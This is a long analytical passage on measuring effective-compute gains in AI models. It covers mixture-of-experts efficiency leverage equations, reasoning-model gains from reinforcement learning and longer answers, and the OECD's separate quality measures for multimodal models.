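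The usual formula for training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, ignores the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models on texts of 8,192 tokens. Their designs used 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter per token rather than 6, so the formula missed 14 to 65% of the compute. These models were small, and the formula misses a smaller share in wide models.

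### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues call their measure efficiency leverage. It is the compute-equivalent gain at equal loss, with dense models as the reference method.

They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data at each compute budget, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They then varied one characteristic at a time, at budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Adding experts without changing the compute per token always lowered the loss, down to the smallest activation ratio they tried, 0.8%. Finer granularity lowered the loss up to a granularity of about 12, then raised it. One shared expert was slightly better than none, and other design choices made little difference. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grew with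 the compute budget.

They combined the three main effects in one equation:

gain = Â^(a + d × log C + β × log G + γ × (log G)²)

C is training compute and G is granularity. Â is almost exactly the activation ratio plus 0.0163, an adjustment that makes the gain level off in extremely sparse models. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduce its results. For a dense model, Â is about 1, so the gain is also about 1.

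For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.0473 and the exponent is

1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 − 0.117 × 3.585 + 0.0167 × 12.85 = −0.649

The predicted gain is 0.0473^(−0.649), or 7.2. The next table applies the equation to other models with a granularity of 12.

| Activation ratio | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^22 FLOP | Gain at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
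| 7.8% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

At an activation ratio of 3.1%, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.26. The experiments behind the equation stopped below 10^21 FLOP, so the last column extrapolates the equation by more than three orders of magnitude. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. One multiplier would then work at every scale, but Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest that this isn't true of the models they trained.

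### Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart

To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. If we treat the two as equally capable, the gain is the ratio of their training compute, and that ratio depends on how we count compute.

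| What the count includes | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 7.2 |
| Active parameters and attention between tokens | 9.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.3 |
| Total parameters | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.35 |

The last row overstates the computation because it counts operations that never took place. An analyst who knew only the total parameters could easily make this mistake, and would conclude that the new architecture was almost three times less efficient than the old one.

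The second row uses the attention formula in Tian and colleagues' appendix and assumes that both models trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, the longest they support. Attention between tokens adds 79% to Ling-mini-beta's compute and 31% to the dense model's. The paper's "over 7x" is therefore a ratio of active parameters. The ratio of operations is closer to 5, and would be about 6 if the texts were half as long.

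The result also depends on what counts as the same capability. The dense model outscored Ling-mini-beta by 48.0 to 35.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Ling-mini-beta led by 51.8 to 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test. A capability scale based mainly on one kind of test would give a different gain. The training losses differed by only about 0.01, and the paper is inconsistent about which model's loss was lower. This uncertainty is minor, because if the removable part of the loss is about 1 and falls with compute to the power 0.093, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to about 11% of compute.

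The choice of dense reference model matters more. By Tian and colleagues' scaling laws, the compute-optimal dense model for 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would have about 19 billion parameters and be trained on 330 billion tokens. The 6.1-billion-parameter dense model was much smaller and trained for much longer, as developers often prefer because small models are cheaper to run. A compute-optimal dense model would have matched Ling-mini-beta with less compute, so Ling-mini-beta's effective compute is below 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP if the reference is always compute-optimal. But Ling-mini-beta was also trained for longer than its compute-optimal length, so the original comparison is a reasonable one between two models built to be cheap to run.

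### Why estimates run from below 2 to above 10

Published comparisons give very different gains. The first two rows of the next table come from *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025). Some of the others come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which collected results from earlier papers.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Active share of parameters | Gain over dense |
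|---|---|---|
| Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | 20% | 1.4, by loss |
| Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 20% | at least 1.9, by most benchmarks |
| DeepSeekMoE, compared with Llama 2 7B | 18% | 2.5 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 4.9% | 5.3 to 7.2 |
| Switch Transformer | about 3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, compared with Llama 3.1 405B | not compared | 11 |

Sparsity, meaning a low share of active parameters, explains much of the variation in gains. The three models with about a fifth of their parameters active have gains of 2.5 or less, and the two with 5% or less have gains of 5 or more. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is less reliable because it is a ratio of chip-hours on different chips, and because DeepSeek-V3 and its comparison model also differ in attention mechanism, numerical precision and data.

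The first two gains are low partly because Li, Xuyang and colleagues wanted the dense model to have as many total parameters as the mixture-of-experts model, so that both would use the same amount of memory. They also tuned the dense model's shape. At the smaller size, they trained one dense model with the same compute as the mixture-of-experts model and another with 1.8 times as much. The mixture-of-experts model's loss was a little more than halfway between the two, which implies a gain of about 1.4.

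Limited memory can remove the advantage. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted one law to more than 280 dense and mixture-of-experts models. The law predicts that with 10^24 FLOP for training, the best model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip is dense, while the best one for eight such chips has 16 experts. A small mixture-of-experts model can still beat a dense one of the same total size if it trains on more data, which Ludziejewski and colleagues confirmed with models of 1.1 billion parameters.

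In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models were more efficient than dense models only up to a certain size. They had trained every model on the same amount of data, but as Tian and colleagues point out, mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' scaling law, the best dense model for 10^20 FLOP has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 0.67 billion active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. Once researchers adjusted the amount of data for each model, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with scale.

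The same effect appears at very small scales. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 2,000 training runs for *Slicing and Dicing*. With the original amount of data, their mixture-of-experts models with 10 or 20 million active parameters never beat dense ones. When they increased the data 20-fold for the 10-million-parameter models and 5-fold for the 20-million-parameter models, the results resembled those of larger models, where the experts did help.

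A FLOP count leaves out this greater need for data. The best 2-billion-parameter model in Li, Xuyang and colleagues' experiments needed 4.6 times as many tokens as its dense counterpart. When they repeated data instead of adding new data, the loss rose only slightly, but the benchmark results changed much more. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat a dense model with almost twice the compute on 12 of the 16 benchmarks in their main table when trained on fresh data, but on only 4 when trained on repeated data.

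Hardware also reduces the gain. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found, like Tian and colleagues, that at a fixed number of FLOP the sparsest model always had the lowest predicted loss. But very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips and so use less of the chips' capacity. For a cluster of four machines running for five days, their fitted laws predicted that a less sparse model would be best, with a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. The gain is therefore smaller when measured in chip-hours than in FLOP. An analyst who estimates a sparse model's FLOP from chip-hours will also overstate its compute if they assume a utilisation typical of dense models.

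Poor tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. In *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues showed that, with the right setup, the best learning rate for a small model also suits a wider one and barely changes when experts are added, but it does change with granularity. Reusing one learning rate for every design will therefore make some look worse than they are. Tian and colleagues give this as one reason why a 2024 study by Jakub Krajewski and colleagues found gains above 10, along with that study's different definition of granularity and sparser models.

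### Predicting a configuration nobody has trained

The simplest capability regression would have one dummy variable for mixture-of-experts models. Its coefficient would be an average over whichever models were in the data. Suppose half of them have an activation ratio of 20% and 10^20 FLOP, and half have a ratio of 3.1% and 10^22 FLOP. Tian and colleagues' equation gives gains of 2.1 for the first group and 7.2 for the second. The dummy would give both groups the geometric mean, about 3.9. It would give the same gain to a later model with a ratio of 0.8% and 10^24 FLOP, for which the equation predicts 19.7.

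A regression on characteristics can do much better, at least within one laboratory. Tian and colleagues fitted their equation only to designs with gains below 6 and tested it on those with higher gains, which is harder than predicting designs held out at random. The predictions were close. For Ling-mini-beta's actual compute and activation ratio, the equation gives a gain of 6.5, between the 5.3 and 7.2 in the earlier table. The paper lists the model's granularity as 12, but the widths it reports imply 10.7. Both values are equally close to the optimum, so the discrepancy doesn't change the estimate.

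The equation is less accurate for another laboratory's models. The proportions that Li, Xuyang and colleagues report imply an activation ratio of about 15% for their 2-billion-parameter model. At that model's compute, the equation predicts a gain of 2.3 with a granularity of 2 and 2.8 with a granularity of 12, but the measured gain was 1.4. The dense baseline, the data and the requirement of equal total size all differed, so the equation isn't necessarily wrong about Ant Group's own models. But an error of up to a factor of two is large when the gain is so small. Tian and colleagues say the main advantage of predicting gains instead of losses is that the predictions don't depend on a particular dataset, and this comparison gives some reason to doubt that.

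Predicting the loss itself seems easier. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) predicted it from five characteristics: total parameters, active parameters, tokens, the number of active experts and the proportion of those that are shared. They fitted a law to 446 runs with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and tested it on models with up to 9 billion. The average error in loss was 0.0059, compared with 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two older laws refitted to the same runs. By the rough conversion used for Ling-mini-beta, these errors are equivalent to about 7%, 18% and 21% of compute. To estimate the gain over dense models, an analyst would still need a dense curve fitted to the same data.

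Individual coefficients are less trustworthy than the predictions. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) came closest to an ordinary hedonic regression. It regressed the log of the loss on the logs of model characteristics, for models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and a fixed number of training tokens. Total parameters alone explained 92.6% of the variation, active parameters alone explained 64.1%, and total parameters and sparsity together explained 98.3%. Total parameters, active parameters and their interaction gave the best fit, 98.8%, but these variables were so closely correlated that the regression could not separate their effects, a problem the BLS economists also had with cloud processors.

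In this regression, sparsity increases the loss, whereas Tian and colleagues found that it improves efficiency. The two results are compatible because this regression holds total parameters fixed, while Tian and colleagues hold active parameters fixed. With total parameters fixed, a sparser model uses fewer of them on each token and performs worse. A sparser model with the same number of active parameters has more parameters in total. Doubling the number of experts then almost doubles the total, and Liew and colleagues' coefficients imply that the loss falls by about 2%. An analyst who used the sparsity coefficient from one regression in the other would get the direction of the effect wrong.

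The disagreement over shared experts is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues found that models with shared experts did significantly better than those without, and Tian and colleagues recommend using one. In the *Slicing and Dicing* experiments, shared experts made no difference or made the model worse. The effect is usually small, so a regression could leave them out with little loss of accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as compute increases, which suggests that such details matter less in large models.

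Sparsity and scale matter much more, and the available scaling laws give the same direction for both effects. Samira Abnar and colleagues also found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) that larger, sparser models did better at a fixed compute budget. A regression could therefore rank most new configurations correctly and estimate their gains to within perhaps a factor of two. It would need separate variables for training compute and the activation ratio, and an interaction term between them.

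### Disclosure and the dense baseline

Anyone can read the number of experts, their size and the number active per token from an open-weight model's published files. Some developers also put the parameter counts in the model's name. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active. Zhao and colleagues compiled such figures for the main open models and found that most activated 8 or 9 experts per token, and that Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activated 4% or less of their parameters.

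The files don't show the training data or how carefully the developer tuned the model, and Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often keep training details private. For most proprietary models, an outside analyst also lacks the parameter counts, so they can't put an activation ratio into the equation or calculate training compute from active parameters. At best, the analyst knows that the model has experts and can use only the dummy variable, which gives an average effect. The developer has all the missing numbers and could report them in a few lines. Wan and colleagues recommend stating FLOP per token, active parameters and total parameters together.

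Developers can still train a dense model for comparison, but a full-size one is expensive. For a mixture-of-experts model with a 3.1% activation ratio trained on 10^25 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' equation predicts a 14.5-fold efficiency gain, so a dense model would need about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match it.

The developer could use less compute by comparing the two architectures at a hundredth of the scale. At 10^23 FLOP the predicted gain is 9.1, so the pair of runs would take about 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth of the compute of the full-size model. The developer would then have to extrapolate the result by two orders of magnitude. If the gain stopped growing at 10^23 FLOP, it would be 9.1 at full scale instead of 14.5, which is lower by a factor of 1.6. Outsiders could run the same test on public data, but they would measure the architecture's value under their own training recipe. The gap between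 Ant Group's equation and Li, Xuyang and colleagues' results suggests that the developer's figure could be quite different.

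## Reasoning-trained models

A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model go through the same kind of training, so an analyst can compare them at equal loss. A reasoning-trained model differs from its predecessor in both its training and how it answers. Its reinforcement-learning stage uses problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The trained model writes a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

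An effective-compute estimate therefore also has to account for the compute used in reinforcement learning and the inference compute used per answer. The developer runs the reinforcement-learning stage once, but every answer requires inference compute. A user can change that amount after training ends by letting the model think for longer, so one trained model can have several levels of capability. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, so a regression on earlier models has no coefficient for either kind of compute.

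### Matching o1 with extra pretraining

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's training compute to get the compute-equivalent gain.

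Suppose the ordinary model scores 50% and, on the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A reasoning model that scores 75% has log-odds of 1.1, so its effective compute is 10 times higher. A score of 77% would make it about 12.5 times higher. A two-point difference matters much more near the top of the curve, where a score of 95% implies a gain of about 475 times and a score of 97% implies about 1,450 times.

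For o1 at its high reasoning setting, Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They thought this was plausibly larger than the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, although Tian and colleagues' equation gives similar figures for very sparse models at 10^24 FLOP.

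The gain from reasoning depends heavily on the benchmark. With up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models barely stood out on a test of creative writing or on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken.

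Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer. One exception is AidanBench, an open-ended test on which o1 beat GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably had more training compute. But benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, so averaging over them probably overstates the gain on other work. A capability regression would have the same bias, because its coefficient for reasoning training depends on the mix of tests in the capability scale.

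### Doubts about the estimate

The pairs of models are partly guesses. Ho and Berg treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training because Anthropic described 3.7 with extended thinking off as an upgraded version of 3.5. They also compared GPT-4o with o3, though they acknowledged that OpenAI might have built o3 from GPT-4.1. Lorica later reported that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, which makes the comparison more reasonable. Pretraining therefore probably explains little of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, whichever model OpenAI started from.

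Ho and Berg also had too few data points. They could not fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, they had no compute estimates for Gemini, and Llama had no clear reasoning model. Some models may also have been trained on the test questions.

The fitted curve overstates the effect of compute because later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small. In the example above, if a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.8 to the log-odds instead of 1.1, a score of 75% would imply a gain of 24 instead of 10.

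For large gains, the comparison model could not exist. Ho and Berg doubt that there is enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4, xAI's model from July 2025. A developer could add synthetic text, but that would probably change the curve. This is the same problem as with a reference method that stops improving, except that here the sigmoid still produces a finite number, which looks more reliable than it is.

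### Better training or longer answers

Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking on or off, Ho and Berg could divide its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet into two parts. On a log scale, roughly half of the gain came from the change to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and the other half came from turning extended thinking on. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2.

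The half that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some benefit from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another factor of 10 to 20.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that longer answers account for most of the gain. He plotted the same two models' scores against the number of tokens they wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the token count, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only slightly below that line. Reinforcement learning had therefore added a little at equal length, but most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

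Ord also cites two studies in which 1,000 times as much inference compute had about the same effect as 100 times as much training compute. By that ratio, k times as much inference compute is equivalent to k^(2/3) times as much training compute. Answers 30 times as long are then equivalent to 9.7 times as much training compute, almost all of Ho and Berg's central gain of 10. The rule is rough, and one of the studies used board games instead of language models, so it can't show whether longer answers account for half of the gain or nearly all of it.

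Part of the disagreement is about how to divide the gain between reinforcement learning and the use of more tokens. The ordinary model could not have used 30 times as many tokens as effectively, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to do so. Each change alone has a much smaller effect than the two together, so the share assigned to each depends on how the analyst divides the joint effect. A regression can represent the joint effect with an interaction term instead of dividing it.

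### Inference compute as a characteristic

Let k be a model's inference compute per answer, divided by that of an ordinary model's answer. The capability regression then becomes

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + g × reasoning + c × reasoning × log₁₀(k)

where reasoning is 1 for reasoning-trained models and 0 for others. The compute-equivalent gain is

gain = 10^(g/b) × k^(c/b)

The first factor is the gain at equal answer length, and the second is the gain from longer answers. Ord's rule implies that c/b is about 2/3. Suppose the gain at equal length is 1.5, an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, and the developer trained the reasoning model with 10^25 FLOP.

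| Tokens per answer | Compute-equivalent gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30,000 | 14 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 32 | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The developer trained only one model, but its effective compute varies by a factor of more than 20. The figures for long answers are the least certain, because the straight line eventually ends. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which performance on mathematics and logic problems stopped improving or got worse as the chain of thought grew longer.

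To estimate c, an analyst needs to know how much inference compute each model used, but this information is often unavailable. Even with the data, the number of tokens a model wrote is a poor explanatory variable, because models write more on harder problems. Laber and colleagues tested five related reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of problem with adjustable difficulty, such as adding a list of numbers. As the lists got longer, the models made more mistakes, and even their correct answers took more tokens. A regression of success on tokens written could therefore suggest that thinking longer makes a model worse. The analyst should instead use the number of tokens a model was allowed to write, and ideally test each model with several limits.

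The same experiments give a reason to treat answer length separately from model size. The smallest model could typically add lists of about 26 numbers, while the largest could add lists of about 364. But the larger models did not consistently need fewer tokens for a list of a given length. Since compute per token is proportional to model size, the largest model used roughly 47 times as much compute as the smallest for an answer of the same length. Models with the same token limit can therefore use very different amounts of compute.

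### Fixed budgets and curves

A simpler treatment is to compare all models at a fixed budget, such as 10,000 tokens per answer. This gives each model a single effective-compute figure, but the choice of budget largely determines the result. Any choice also becomes outdated as models learn to reason more concisely. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath test, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, and a budget in dollars would show a smaller improvement than one in tokens.

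A fair comparison also gives the ordinary model the same inference budget. An ordinary model can use extra inference compute by making many short attempts, if there is a way to choose the best one. In the example, suppose repeated attempts within a 30,000-token budget improve the ordinary model as much as 3.1 times the training compute would. The reasoning model's gain at that budget then falls from 14 to 4.7.

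Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured something similar with small language models that play chess. Reinforcement learning made the models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. For all but the smallest models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right, and sometimes reduced it slightly. More pretraining often helped more than reinforcement learning did. A user who can check every attempt, for example by running tests on some kinds of code, would therefore gain much less from reinforcement learning than a user who needs one answer.

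The third treatment is to report the whole curve of gain against budget instead of one number. The curve shows how much of the gain depends on long answers, and a reader who needs a single figure can take it at the budget that fits their purpose. Reporting the curve requires more testing, but the tests cost far less than training another model.

A single number may be enough to replace the curve when both models are reasoning models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens over a range of budgets, and GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. If two curves stay a constant factor apart, that factor describes the difference at every budget. By Ord's rule, a factor of 3 in tokens is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 in training compute. This method doesn't work for comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because the ordinary model gains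 much less from a longer answer.

A published curve is the best option when developers are willing to test at several budgets. The regression is more useful for models that nobody has tested that way. A fixed budget is defensible only if it appears next to every figure that depends on it.

### What reinforcement-learning compute buys

When Ho and Berg made their estimates, they could ignore the compute used in the reasoning stage because it had probably added less than 20% to training compute. As that stage grows, analysts have to decide how to account for it.

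Ord compared the value of reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute using charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar rise, from about 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

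A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is therefore worth about a threefold increase in inference, or about 2.2 times as much pretraining under the 2/3 rule. The next table applies this to a model with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Value in pretraining compute, compared with the first row | Value per FLOP of training, compared with the first row |
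|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP | 22 | 0.2 |

At first, reinforcement learning looks like a large efficiency gain because it improves the model while adding little to total compute. Once it makes up most of the total, it becomes a less efficient use of compute than pretraining. A regression that adds pretraining and reinforcement-learning FLOP together and has one dummy variable for reasoning training would not capture this reversal. The regression needs a separate term for the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute.

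In a reply to Ord for Epoch AI's newsletter, one writer agrees that extra inference often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning but would take the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts, and better algorithms can change the slopes. In one study, a newer reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope in the table's example would make the step from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP equivalent to about 22 times as much pretraining, but total compute would rise 50-fold, so the step would still be less efficient than pretraining.

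### The growth of the reinforcement-learning stage

Reinforcement learning took up a growing share of training between 2024 and 2026. Ord suggests that it might have added about 1% to o1's pretraining compute and 10% to o3's. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply total training compute by 5.5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by using a smaller model and concentrating on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

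Kourabi and Patel (January 2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote that major capability gains were coming from more reinforcement-learning compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), from Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the underlying model, and that it had increased the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained base. To estimate the coefficient on reinforcement-learning compute, an analyst needs two models that share a base and differ mainly in that compute, but few developers have disclosed such pairs.

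Outsiders who estimate reinforcement-learning compute from chip time also have to guess how fully the chips were used. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pretraining, so the reinforcement-learning estimate can vary fourfold even if the chip-hours are exact.

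### Newer scaling studies

Ord's figures treat the value of reinforcement learning as independent of the model it starts from. Shen and colleagues tested this with chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted the law

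success rate = f(pretraining loss) + s × log₁₀(reinforcement-learning compute / 10^20)

where s is the improvement from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They also improved faster, since s rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

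The gain from reasoning training therefore probably depends on scale, as it does for a mixture-of-experts design, so a multiplier measured on a small model would be too low for a large one. The fitted law also implies that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The compute budgets were at most 10^21 FLOP, so these figures give little guidance on the right share for a frontier model.

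Researchers have not settled the shape of the curve either. Under a log-linear law, every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, while under a sigmoid, improvements shrink as the model approaches a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that both closely approximate the effect of reinforcement learning over a limited range. A good fit to past runs therefore doesn't show which law to extrapolate. Shen and colleagues chose the log-linear form partly because most of their runs ended too early to reveal a ceiling.

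Reinforcement learning can be predictable with a suitable measure of performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The agents' average game scores did not extrapolate well, but their Elo ratings, calculated from how often one agent outscored another, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. However, Zheng and colleagues tested only two games, and in one of them the best model size sometimes fell as compute increased. They doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

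Zheng and colleagues also describe an earlier measure, intrinsic performance, which rates an agent by the least training compute needed to match its performance. This is the same measure as effective compute, and it works within one game because the researchers can train as many comparison agents as they like.

### Whether ordinary counterparts still exist

Ho and Berg could compare o1 with GPT-4o, but outsiders rarely have such a pair for models released in 2026. They also lack a curve for ordinary GPT models that reaches the newest models' scores. GPT-4o scores 127 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, so an analyst would have to extend the curve across most of that gap. The result would still depend on the choice of test, because GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

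Developers are in a better position because they can evaluate their models as they were before reasoning training, as shown by OpenAI's loss measurements for 13 base models, which Cotra and Denain analysed. A developer could give a base model just enough further training to follow instructions, test it alongside the finished model at several budgets, and report the difference. Loss alone can't replace these tests because it doesn't measure any benefit from longer answers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI found that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

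Even a base model may no longer be free of reasoning training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model R1, then built the released R1 from DeepSeek-V3. Comparing these two would understate what reasoning training added, because DeepSeek-V3 had already learned some of it. Researchers can avoid this with open models by controlling the pretraining text and applying different amounts of reinforcement learning to the same base, as Shen and colleagues did, but so far only at small scale.

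Some recent models also need less visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-step questions without writing down the steps. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that this ability seemed to be growing exponentially, apparently not because of reinforcement learning, and that it might require larger models. If a new model solves in one token a problem that took an older one 1,000 tokens, a regression should attribute the improvement to training rather than to answer length. An analyst who assumes that all reasoning gains come from long answers would set k to 1 for the new model and credit it with almost no gain.

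## Image, audio, video and robot-control models

Reasoning-trained models and their ordinary predecessors both answer in text, so an analyst can give them the same questions. An image generator or a robot controller may have no predecessor that can attempt the same tasks. A text-only language model can't produce a photograph or move a robot's arm, so if it is the reference method, it is unclear what "the same capability" would mean.

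### When the reference method has nothing to score

If the reference method is a text-only model, the compute it would need to match an image generator is undefined. It produces no photographs to rate, so the capability regression has no outcome for it at any level of compute. When an old method's score instead levels off below a new method's, the matching compute is infinite, but the old method still has a score.

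Whether the reference method could match a newer model with a finite amount of compute depends on how strictly the analyst defines that method. A Transformer predicts the next token whatever the tokens stand for, so an engineer could convert pictures into tokens and train that older architecture on them. Under Hernandez and Brown's rule, the reference method can use more data but no cleverer techniques. The compute needed may therefore be finite if pictures converted into tokens are just more data, but the reference method can't use the conversion if it is itself an invention.

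A text-only model can also draw by writing a program that produces a picture. If people rated these pictures, a curve through the ratings might give a finite estimate of the compute such a model would need to match an image model, but only by extrapolating from simple diagrams to photographs. The economists' reservation price doesn't help either, because analysts estimate it from sales, and no comparable data exist for a model that produces no images at any level of compute.

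### Separate quality measures in the OECD's price indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) faced a similar problem with prices, because a transcript, a picture and a paragraph have no common unit of quality. The method note for the OECD's *AIKoD data* gives each modality its own measures.

| Modality | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | Weighted average of benchmark scores | Dollars per million tokens |
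| Speech to text | 1 − (word error rate / 100) | Dollars per hour of audio |
| Text to image | Preference rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | Dollars per 100 images |
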